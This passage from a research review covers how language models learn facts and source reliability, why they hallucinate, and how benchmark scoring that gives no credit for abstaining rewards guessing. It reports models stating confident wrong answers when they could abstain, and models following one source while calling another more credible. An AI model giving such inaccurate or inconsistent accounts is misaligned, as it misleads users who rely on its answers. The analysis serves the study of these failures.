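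Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found a larger saving under narrower conditions. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained with full web addresses on 60 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, matched an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, but only when the prompt contained five worked examples. With those examples, after the full 100 billion tokens, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8 on nine tests and the ordinary one 46.7, so the 40% saving in text corresponds to a difference of about one point. Without the examples, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7. They also tried Gao and colleagues' two-phase method and got no improvement, possibly because they used different data and a different way of scoring.

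In this study, labeling pages with their FineWeb-Edu quality score instead of their address didn't help at all. The filter had already removed everything below 3, so the labels had only three possible values and gave the model little information. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues used the scores before rounding, and with these the model again matched the 100-billion-token result after 60 billion tokens. Giving the model both the address and the finer score brought no further gain.

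These experiments provide fairly good evidence that source labels speed up learning, but much less evidence about reliability. None of Fan and colleagues' nine tests measures whether a model holds false beliefs, and a model could learn faster from every source, good and bad, without learning which to believe.

### Can a model learn to discount a source?

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and facts about 4,000 famous people. In the title, "trust" means only that the model answers later questions as if a source's statements were true. The experiment had four steps.

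1. The researchers replaced each person's name with a random alias, such as "xyz". They wrote definitions that link an alias to a person, for example "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The first word is a tag, a random string that stands for a source.
2. In the first round of fine-tuning, the model saw definitions along with questions and answers about the aliases. Under one tag, the answers always fitted the person in the definition: asked what xyz did, the answer was "Queen". Under the other tag, the answers never fitted.
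3. In the second round, the model saw only definitions, for new aliases and different people. Some had the reliable tag and some the unreliable one.
4. The researchers then asked the model questions about the new aliases.

The model answered more of these questions correctly when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small, but it held up over 20 repetitions with new tags and aliases. The second round contained no questions, so it didn't reward the model for treating the tags differently. The first round must therefore have changed how the model learned from later text.

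The researchers have a partial explanation. Each training example pushes the parameters in some direction, called its gradient. After the first round, they measured how closely the gradient of a new definition matched the gradients of the questions and answers that belong to it. The match was closer for definitions with the reliable tag, so learning one of these also moves the model further towards the right answers than learning one with the unreliable tag. They found no trace of the tag in the model's internal activations when it answered a question, which suggests that the model doesn't look up where a claim came from when answering. If so, it would have no good way to tell a user which source an answer is based on.

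The effect disappeared when the definition gave the person's name before the alias, and in the main experiment it was barely noticeable in models with fewer than a billion parameters. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the gap between the two tags widened, but definitions with a tag the model had never seen did better than those with the reliable tag. On that question, the model gave less weight to the unreliable source but didn't favour the reliable one over an unfamiliar one, and the researchers don't know why.

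In another variation, one tag marked definitions that were right 95% of the time, rather than always, and the other marked definitions that were wrong 95% of the time. The model still absorbed false definitions from the mostly reliable source more than true definitions from the mostly unreliable one, even though it had seen answers that contradicted the false ones. Favoring the more reliable source is sensible on average, but it could make a model's mistakes unusually hard to correct when they come from a respected reference work.

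*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) gave much clearer evidence that a model can learn which sources to believe. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on text about 60 invented chatbots, each described differently by two invented news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions with no outlet named, which agreed with one outlet or the other. The researchers then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots do. It gave the TechNews version 60% of the time when the outlets had been equally reliable, 92% when TechNews had been right 75% of the time, and 100% when TechNews had been right 90% of the time.

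However, the model only had to repeat a description. When Berglund and colleagues asked it to behave the way the more reliable source had described, early results were inconclusive. Both experiments also used small, artificial datasets in which the source was always labelled and the evidence about it was plain, which is seldom true of real web pages.

The larger problem is that neither model had access to the truth, so a source counted as reliable if it agreed with the rest of the training text. On a topic where most of the text repeats a myth, the same mechanism would favour sources that repeat it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn of this, giving conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings as examples. Source learning can therefore help a model resolve disagreements when most of its training text is correct, but people still have to make sure that most of the text is correct.

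### When sources conflict in the prompt

Chatbots increasingly look things up, so they also meet conflicting sources while answering. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables with contradictory facts about an invented person, place or product. They compared the probability of answer A with and without named sources:

Source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables alone)

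Because the facts and the sources were invented, the models couldn't rely on memorised information. Most gave the greatest weight to government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts. Newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers also carried more weight. Nobody had trained the models on this task, so they presumably learned the ranking from their ordinary training.

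The ranking is reasonable, if crude, but repetition easily overturned it. When the researchers showed the social media user's table twice, all 13 models switched from the government's version to the user's, with an average shift of 30 percentage points, although the second copy came from the same user and added no evidence. When two different users each had a table, the shift was 34 points. When the researchers named both users above a single table, the shift was only 6 points and the models still preferred the government's version. The number of copies therefore affected the models far more than the number of users.

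Repeated text has a similar advantage in pretraining, where a claim copied across a thousand websites counts toward the loss a thousand times. Developers can delete exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to find.

Schuster and colleagues repeated the test with "Can't be answered" as an option, which is arguably the right choice when two equally plausible tables disagree and neither has a source. Eight of the 13 models gave this option a probability below 10%. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the models followed one source but named the other as more credible when asked directly.

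Telling the models to ignore repetition helped somewhat, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to answer prompts containing a repeated table as the original model answered them without the repetition. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preference. It also worked for types of source that weren't included in the training. Experts didn't have to supply any answers, but deliberate post-training was needed to correct a bias that remained after the models' earlier training.

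Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, shows that newer models can weigh a source by its record when they are given that record. In a made-up village, one man had predicted the river's level correctly in 18 weeks out of 20 and another in 10. All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave the better forecaster's new river forecasts 15.5 to 41.1 points more credence on a 100-point scale. They gave his claims about spirits almost no extra credence, which seems reasonable because success at predicting river levels is poor evidence of knowledge about spirits.

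In another of Guan's tests, however, the models rated meaningless New Age statements as more credible from a spiritual leader than from a physicist in most conditions. When Guan reworded the statements in equally meaningless physics vocabulary, most of the ratings favoured the physicist. What looks like judging a source's credibility may partly be recognising whether the words suit the speaker.

### The case for keeping some bad text

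If a model can learn to tell sources apart, removing every bad source could deprive it of something useful. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with toxic text in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on the same amount of clean web text, plus a share of 4chan posts ranging from 0% to 25%.

As expected, more 4chan text made the untreated models more toxic, but it also made the toxicity easier to remove. One method, called steering, finds a direction in the model's internal activations that separates toxic from harmless text, and pushes the activations away from the toxic side as the model writes. Preference training and supervised fine-tuning were also tested. The table gives toxicity scores on a 100-point scale.

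| Treatment | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |

Weak steering barely affected the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Strong steering damaged that ability noticeably, and more so in the model trained on 4chan text, so the score of 2.6 came with worse text prediction. Steering worked best when about 10% of the training text came from 4chan, and less well above that. The benefit for supervised fine-tuning was small.

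Li and colleagues explain the result by how models represent concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so concepts share directions and interfere with one another. With vᵢ for the direction of concept i, they measure its worst overlap with any other:

Entanglement of i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

In a very small model trained on artificial sequences, a concept that was rare in the training data overlapped more with other concepts, and the overlap shrank as examples became more common. If this holds for toxicity, a model trained on little toxic text would not represent it separately, and trying to reduce it would also disturb other things. Simple classifiers detected toxicity from the larger models' activations more accurately after those models were trained on 4chan, which fits this account, but the average gain was only about one percentage point.

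This is good evidence that a cleaner corpus doesn't always make a better finished model, and it shows why developers shouldn't judge a corpus by the base model alone. But the models were small, and the experiment tested toxic text rather than false text. Abuse is usually recognisable from its wording, so a model can learn what it looks like and developers can then suppress it. A forged medical study can't be recognised this way, because its author wrote it to resemble a real one. Li and colleagues didn't test whether adding false claims to a corpus makes them easier to remove, and the poisoning experiment is a reason to be careful about trying it with medical text.

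## Why does a model trained on error-free text still state falsehoods?

A model trained only on true sentences would still make things up. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove this for base models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* and give a lower limit on how often it happens. They also argue that the problem persists after post-training because developers care about tests that reward guessing.

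An earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), begins with a small test. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

### Writing and judging

A model's plausible outputs, which exclude gibberish, are either valid (the set V) or erroneous (the set E). An output is erroneous if it contains at least one falsehood. The training text contains only members of V. The error rate, err, is the probability that the trained model writes a member of E.

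Now consider a task that looks easier. Someone shows the model an output and asks whether it is valid. Half the outputs in this test come from real text, and half are errors picked at random. Nobody trained the model for this, but its probabilities provide a rule: accept an output if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise reject it. Let m be the share of test outputs that the rule gets wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that

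err ≥ 2m − |V| / |E| − δ

If a model's probabilities don't separate valid outputs from errors, the model must also write errors, roughly twice as often as the rule misjudges outputs. The second term, |V|/|E|, is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between how often the model writes outputs whose probability is above the threshold and how often those outputs occur in real text.

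Calibration here means matching the frequencies of the text, not being right 80% of the time when claiming 80% confidence. Pretraining pushes a model towards this kind of calibration. If a model produced its high-probability outputs too often, scaling their probabilities down would reduce the pretraining loss. δ is the slope of the loss under that scaling, so it should be small if the model has been optimised well.

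The rule can fail by accepting an error. Errors make up half the test, so each one accepted adds 1/(2|E|) to m. The rule accepts an error only if the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, and that probability counts toward err, so each of these mistakes adds at least twice as much to err as to m.

The rule can also reject valid text. If 30% of real text consists of outputs below the threshold, the rule wrongly rejects all of it, which is 15% of the test. A calibrated model also writes below-threshold outputs about 30% of the time, give or take δ. Few of these can be valid, because there are only |V| valid outputs and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so their combined probability is at most |V|/|E|. Nearly all of the 30% must therefore be errors, which is again about twice the 15%.

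The argument doesn't depend on a model being a neural network or predicting one token at a time, so it applies to other designs too. But it matters only where m is large, as it is for birthdays, which follow no pattern. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so m is small and base models seldom misspell words.

### The missing birthday

Suppose the training text never gives a certain woman's birthday. Ignoring leap years, one date is valid and 364 are errors. With no information about the date, a sensible model gives each one a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date, including the right one. It classifies all the errors correctly and all the valid outputs wrongly, which makes m 0.5. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

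How often a model faces this problem depends on how many birthdays are missing from the text, which can be estimated from the text itself. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next item will be new as roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this estimate to derive the first version of the bound. One of their examples is a sentence about what Alexa Wilkins had for lunch last Tuesday, where, and why. No rule lets a reader work out whether such a sentence is true, and most sentences like it would be false. If half of these sentences appear only once in the training text, a calibrated model should make up about half of those it writes.

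Kalai and Vempala's proof covered only text written without a prompt, and didn't allow for abstention. Kalai and colleagues added both. Let N be the number of training examples, each a question with a response, and let s be the share of them that give the text's only answer to their question. With |E| now counting the wrong answers to a single question, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

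err ≥ s − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

The 2 is there because each question now has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose the text contains a billion birthday statements, 20% of which are about people whose birthdays are stated only once, and the model is perfectly calibrated. The bound is 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.005, or about 19%. With a million statements, it drops to about 8% because the allowance for sampling error is larger. The usual summary, that the error rate is at least 20% if 20% of the facts appear only once, is therefore about right for very large amounts of text.

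The theorem's bound would hold even if a model memorised every fact that appears only once in its training text. The number of such facts indicates how many others the text must have left out, and the model's errors come from those missing facts.

The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* treats the answers to all the unseen questions as if they were drawn at random after training. It can do this because an answer that isn't in the text can't influence training. No model, however large, can predict such a draw better than chance. The supplement also describes a calibrated model that memorises every answer in the text and guesses evenly about the rest. Its error rate is almost exactly s, so nobody could prove a much higher limit.

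Names of country capitals recur constantly, so s is close to zero for them and the bound gives no reason to expect errors. Base models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues also cite follow-up experiments that largely confirm the link between hallucination and facts that appear only once in the training data. However, the theorem assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to the others, which is truer of birthdays than of most facts. A model may be able to use someone's surname, for example, to help guess where they were born.

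### Facts that recur and still go wrong

A low s doesn't guarantee accuracy. The title of a scientific paper usually appears many times, in the author's CV, in indexes and in other papers. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical reason for models to invent titles, but Galactica still did. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model, since a neural network stores titles less dependably than a database does. A title may also have to appear many times in training before the network stores it reliably, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

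Sometimes a model's design makes errors unavoidable. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model makes the same predictions after "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". It will therefore be wrong at least half the time when choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", no matter how often both sentences appear in its training data.

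### Would it help to add "I don't know" to the text?

The theorem still applies when the training text includes many "I don't know" responses to discourage base models from answering when they shouldn't. Abstentions count as valid in the theorem, and the text can contain any number of them.

A calibrated model says "I don't know" about as often as the people who wrote its training text did, but they knew things that it doesn't. For example, someone writing an obituary knows the person's birthday. Suppose that in the text, 70% of questions about obscure people's birthdays are followed by the correct date and the rest by "I don't know". When asked about people who aren't in the text, a calibrated model can follow the same proportions, abstaining 30% of the time and inventing a date 70% of the time.

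Abstentions in training data help more when developers pair them with questions the model can't answer. The SYNTH models, for instance, learned to decline more often on unfamiliar topics than on familiar ones. But to find out what a model doesn't know, developers have to test it as well as choose sources.

Hallucination is still avoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. The theorem allows this because of its δ term. If the training text nearly always gives a date and the model nearly always abstains, the model writes "I don't know" far more often than the text does, so δ is close to 1 and the bound drops to zero or below.

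So a base model that never errs on such facts must be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, and pretraining works against miscalibration. Post-training can deliberately produce this kind of miscalibration, although training on human ratings can also damage calibration in ways that don't reduce errors.

### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how tests are scored. On most tests, a right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. Even guessing a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, therefore scores better on average than abstaining. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may rank "I don't know" below an answer that contains factual errors.

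Accuracy alone can be misleading. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Most people would rather rely on GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini has the higher accuracy. When researchers told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess every time, its accuracy rose about six points to 21.8%, but its error rate rose about 56 points to 76.7%.

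Penalising errors changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −L. A model that is right with probability q can expect to score

q − L(1 − q)

if it answers. This is above zero only when q > L / (1 + L). With a penalty of 3, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. At 60%, it can expect to lose 0.6 points by answering. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90%.

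School examiners have long used such penalties, as in earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, an approach they call an open rubric. The right penalty varies a lot because inventing an acronym's expansion does less harm than inventing an elevator's weight limit. If the prompt gives the penalty, the same model can guess freely in a quiz and hold back when an error would do serious harm.

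### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects which methods look worth adopting. In February 2026, they gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models and tried a simple method for reducing hallucination, in which the model answers twice, judges whether its answers are consistent, and abstains if they aren't. They ran the test first without mentioning scoring, then with the scoring stated.

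Each cell in the table gives the result without the check, then with it. The share of wrong answers is the published accuracy minus the published score with a one-point penalty.

| Model | Right answers, scoring not stated | Wrong answers, scoring not stated | Accuracy when told to guess | Score when told an error costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 71% → 73% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
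| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 50% → 51% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 51% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 46% → 47% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, even though it removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of them. A team that selects methods by accuracy would therefore reject it. When the scoring was stated, the check raised every model's score.

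The column for guessing isn't directly comparable, though. A model that must always answer can't abstain, so for that column the researchers replaced the check with an instruction to pick the better of the two answers. The gain of one or two points shows that a second attempt helps a little, not that abstaining improves results.

With larger penalties of 3 or 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Changing the instructions therefore isn't sufficient by itself, and some researchers instead train models with a reward for calibration.

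### Are the leaderboards really to blame?

The experiment shows that accuracy scores can make a useful method look bad. It doesn't show that leaderboards are the main reason developers release models that guess, or that new scoring rules would change this. OpenAI released the reasoning version of GPT-5-mini even though, according to the company's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), it scored slightly below the older o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy. This is a partial counterexample to the leaderboard explanation. Developers can also penalise wrong answers in their own training, whatever the public tests reward.

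Three of the four researchers did this work at OpenAI, which has some interest in presenting hallucination as a problem of the whole field's incentives. The argument is still plausible, because developers use test scores to make hundreds of small decisions about data and methods, and those decisions could add up to a bias towards guessing. But it concerns how companies behave, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the proof about pretraining. Practice may already be changing. Kalai and colleagues cite the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which reports a "net score" that subtracts a point for each error.

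"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also concedes that people rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a chatbot something, so tests without one are closer to real use. Sorting every response into right, wrong or abstaining is also crude, since "Sometime in autumn" would have been a good answer to the question about Kalai's birthday.

OpenAI argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, even as models learn more and get better at looking things up, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. When a search turns up nothing, the model must still choose between guessing and saying "I don't know", and accuracy scoring favours the guess.

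### How often the newest models get facts wrong

However, more knowledge has helped a great deal. *AA-Omniscience*, run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, is a closed-book test of difficult factual questions. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. At launch, even the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). As of late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67.

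Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its score implies that it gets about 12% wrong and neither gains nor loses a point on the other 9%, as happens when a model declines to answer. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% correctly and scored 43, one point behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That score implies that it got about 24% wrong and, again, neither gained nor lost a point on 9%. Wrong answers halved between versions although the model declined no more often, so the improvement came mainly from more correct answers.

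Models still guess, however. Claude Fable 5.2 gave a wrong answer, instead of declining, on more than half of the questions it didn't get right. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate. The lowest rate in the earlier ranking was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. OpenAI had argued that it can be easier for a small model to recognize when it can't answer, since one that can't process Māori can decline a question in Māori. But a model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy.

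### Making rare facts more probable

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, object to abstention because it hides a model's errors without correcting them. They prefer to make the true answer more probable. They attribute the errors to models learning common facts at the expense of rare ones. Suppose a corpus states 1,000 times that brand A's shoes are red and once that brand B's shoes are blue. Both statements are true, but the model may learn to continue "shoes are" with "red", whatever the brand.

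Their method, applied during continued pretraining, first lowers the probability of the popular wrong answers and then teaches the right one.

1. The researchers ask a base model many questions and record the answers it finds most probable.
2. For each type of question, they collect the 20 answers that come up most often.
3. They pair the right answer to each question with five wrong ones drawn at random from that list.
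4. They train the model to prefer the right answer in each pair, and at the same time to predict it in the ordinary way.

With a⁺ for the right answer, a⁻ for the wrong one, p for the model's current probabilities and p₀ for those it started with, the loss is

L = − log σ( β [ log (p(a⁺) / p₀(a⁺)) − log (p(a⁻) / p₀(a⁻)) ] ) − λ log p(a⁺)

σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β and λ are settings. The first term, the preference term, depends only on the gap between the two answers, so training can reduce it by making the wrong answer less likely without making the right one any more likely. The last term, which the paper also applies to the question, is there to prevent this. On PopQA, which asks mostly about obscure subjects, the preference term alone lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 13.1% to 9.7%. Ordinary further training raised it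 to 30.0%, and the two together raised it to 37.7%. The accuracy of a larger model, with 14 billion parameters, rose from 19.4% to 63.4%.

These are big gains, but Liu and colleagues trained the models on PopQA questions and appear to have tested them on the same ones. The results show that the method works well for storing facts when someone supplies the answers, not that it makes a model more reliable about anything else. Liu and colleagues report no noticeable decline in other abilities, which seems to understate the losses. Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU hardly changed, but its score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, fell from 71.8 to 66.1.

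The method also cannot help with a birthday that appears nowhere, because it needs the right answer to train on. If the model abstains in that case, it is not withholding a correct answer, since it has none to give.

PretrainRL is better suited to facts that a model has picked up but doesn't produce. Liu and colleagues give the example of Yungay, a town in Peru. When asked what Yungay is the capital of, a model ranked the right answer, Yungay Province, 29th among its candidates, with a probability of about 5.6 × 10⁻³³. They take this as evidence that the fact was in the model's memory. It's a weak example, because the answer mostly repeats the name in the question, and a model could produce it without having learned the fact.

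## Why can a model fail to use what it has read?

A model can memorise a sentence perfectly and still be unable to answer a simple question about it, as Allen-Zhu and Li showed in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* (2023).

They again used invented people, this time 100,000. Each person had one six-sentence biography, which gave the birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work, always in that order. The name appeared only in the first sentence. The researchers trained small models from scratch on these biographies until the models could recite them. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" about one half of the people, and tested them on the other half.

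The models had seen all the answers and had learned what the questions looked like, yet they got only 9.7% right. More than half of the correct answers were birth dates, which came straight after the name in every biography. A larger model that read the biographies 1,350 times failed in the same way.

Changing the pretraining text made a huge difference.

| What the model read in pretraining | Questions answered correctly |
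|---|---|
| One biography per person | 9.7% |
| Five biographies in different words, with the facts in the same order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five biographies in different words and different orders | 96.6% |
| One biography per person, plus questions and answers about half the people | 86.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li fitted simple classifiers to the models' internal activations to test how early in a biography each fact was available. When each person had one biography, the classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name appeared. The model had apparently learned something like "the person who was born on 2 October 1996 and studied communications at MIT works at Meta", and a question that contains only a name doesn't supply those cues. When each person had five varied and shuffled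 biographies, the classifier was nearly always right as soon as the model had read the person's name.

The fix in the last row is less natural, since four out of five training entries were questions and answers, far more than in ordinary pretraining. The model first learned the answers to the questions and only later connected them with the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying for an exam from past papers.

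Developers may not need to present every fact in varied ways. When the researchers added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, accuracy for people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. General text from Wikipedia and books didn't have this effect, so the well-covered examples probably have to resemble the rare ones.

These results are evidence against training on a small corpus that states each fact once, in its best form. A model can fully memorise a true, authoritative sentence and still fail to answer questions about it.

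### The reversal curse

Rewording a fact doesn't help if every version presents it in the same direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Across 1,000 celebrities, it could name a parent 79% of the time. Given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though the researchers asked ten times and counted one right answer as a success.

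The likely reason is that people write about Cruise's mother in texts about Cruise, so his name usually comes first. But nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly what GPT-4 was trained on, so Berglund and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, with 30 paraphrases of each. For facts that ended in a name, the model answered 96.7% of questions correctly when they followed the order of the training sentences, and 0.1% when they reversed it. In a second set of facts, where the name came first, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one when asked for it.

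Models easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so their failure to reverse facts learned in training isn't a failure of logic in the ordinary sense. It follows more or less directly from the pretraining loss. Training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A, but nothing in the loss makes A more probable after B. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested training methods that reduce the problem and found that they work only if the model also has to predict A. Even then, the models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries rather than as one fact.

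More web text doesn't solve the problem either. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) note in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse persists after training on trillions of tokens, since most facts are too rare to appear in both directions. They had some success training on each text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but the names intact.

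### Do recent models still have these problems?

Models still fail to use some of what they have read, though the problems are much smaller than in the early experiments. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the part of the article that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it without the article, two in the original direction and two in reverse.

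GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without writing out their reasoning first, they failed to meet the stricter standard for about a quarter to a third of all facts. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 succeeded on 82.9% in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When it reasoned before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than the others, so the models could recognise answers they couldn't produce. *Distilling Directional Verification* (October 2026) reports the same pattern for parents and children. Models struggle to name the child but can confirm the relationship when they start from the child.

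There is a similar gap between storing and recalling rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited articles and 94.5% from the least visited. It could directly recall 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored rare ones. Reasoning again helped most where recall was weakest. In models designed to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored.

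Wording made no significant difference to overall accuracy, which is a good sign for reliability. Well-known facts appear on the web in many forms, so recent models were probably trained on the variety that Allen-Zhu and Li's models lacked. The answers to some questions could still change with the wording, even if average accuracy does not.

The 95–98% figure is probably an upper limit for facts in general, because Wikipedia is among the best-covered sources in any training set and a hundred words of an article can help a model guess how a sentence ends. Calderon and colleagues did try to exclude guessable facts. A dose in an obscure guideline may not be stored at all. But for well-documented facts, training on the same credible sources again would probably add little, because the model has already stored most of them.

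### Retelling a document

Medical cases and court opinions contain arguments, unlike biographies, which list simple facts. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, tested how models learn such material. They collected 12 computer science papers, 12 US appeals court opinions and 12 medical case reports, all too recent for the open OLMo-2 models to have read. They then had GPT-5-mini retell each document as textbook chapters, blog posts and question-and-answer threads. They call these retellings auxiliary views, to distinguish them from paraphrases, which follow the original paragraph by paragraph and change only the words.

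In one experiment, the researchers resumed pretraining the 7-billion-parameter model from a late checkpoint and mixed the documents into its usual training text for 100 steps. Every version used the same number of tokens about the documents, so adding retellings meant showing the original less often. The table gives the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions afterwards.

| Text about the documents | Facts stated in the original | Conclusions the original doesn't state |
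|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and retellings | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Retellings only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Explanations help a model draw conclusions and, more surprisingly, answer questions about plain facts, even though those questions came from sentences in the original. The retellings contained the exact wording of only 33% of the answers, compared with 70% for the originals, so the model wasn't just seeing the answers more often. However, when the model had to complete a statement with the exact missing words, training on retellings alone worked less well than training on the repeated original. The combination of originals, paraphrases and retellings did best on that test.

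Retellings helped most when they explained the material in a different way. Those written as textbooks, blogs or question threads worked about equally well, while paraphrases added little when each training step included plenty of other text. The ability of the model that wrote the retellings hardly mattered. Lee and colleagues tried eleven versions of this model, and the one that knew least about the subjects produced the most useful text. Versions that wrote more text tended to do better. The benefit also grew with the size of the model being trained, from almost nothing at 1 billion parameters up to 32 billion, the largest size they tested.

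Adding retellings to the paraphrases produced a modest gain of 7.5 points on conclusions, or about 24 of the 322 questions. Even the best version of the 7-billion-parameter model got more than half of the questions about stated facts wrong. Nearly all the retellings were machine-written. A test with human-written ones gave similar results but covered only two documents.

Larger experiments also found that form matters, and that a small model can do the rewriting. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, trained models on equal parts web text and rewritten web text, and averaged their scores on 12 tests of general ability. Rewriting pages as maths problems gave a score of 15.3, tables 14.8, frequently asked questions 14.5 and tutorials 14.3. DCLM, the best ordinary web corpus they tried, scored 13.8. Rewriting pages in the formal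 style of Wikipedia scored 13.1, so making text sound like a credible source was less useful than turning it into problems and explanations. Using models with more than 1 billion parameters to rewrite the pages generally brought no further benefit.

Rewriting is especially useful when there isn't much text. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that continuing to train on a small set of documents is ineffective, and instead expands the set into a much larger synthetic corpus before training. Rewriting doesn't require an expert as long as the model doing it can understand the document, but Lee and colleagues warn that this may not hold in highly specialised fields.

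### What authors leave out

All these methods start from written text, but authors leave out a lot, including the mental steps that Galactica's developers tried to restore with worked solutions. Taylor and colleagues call these steps "missing data" and give the example of averaging 43, 29, 51 and 13. Someone might do the addition mentally and write only "136 ÷ 4 = 34". A reader can fill in the addition, but a model trained to predict the next token has to produce 136 without having seen where it comes from.

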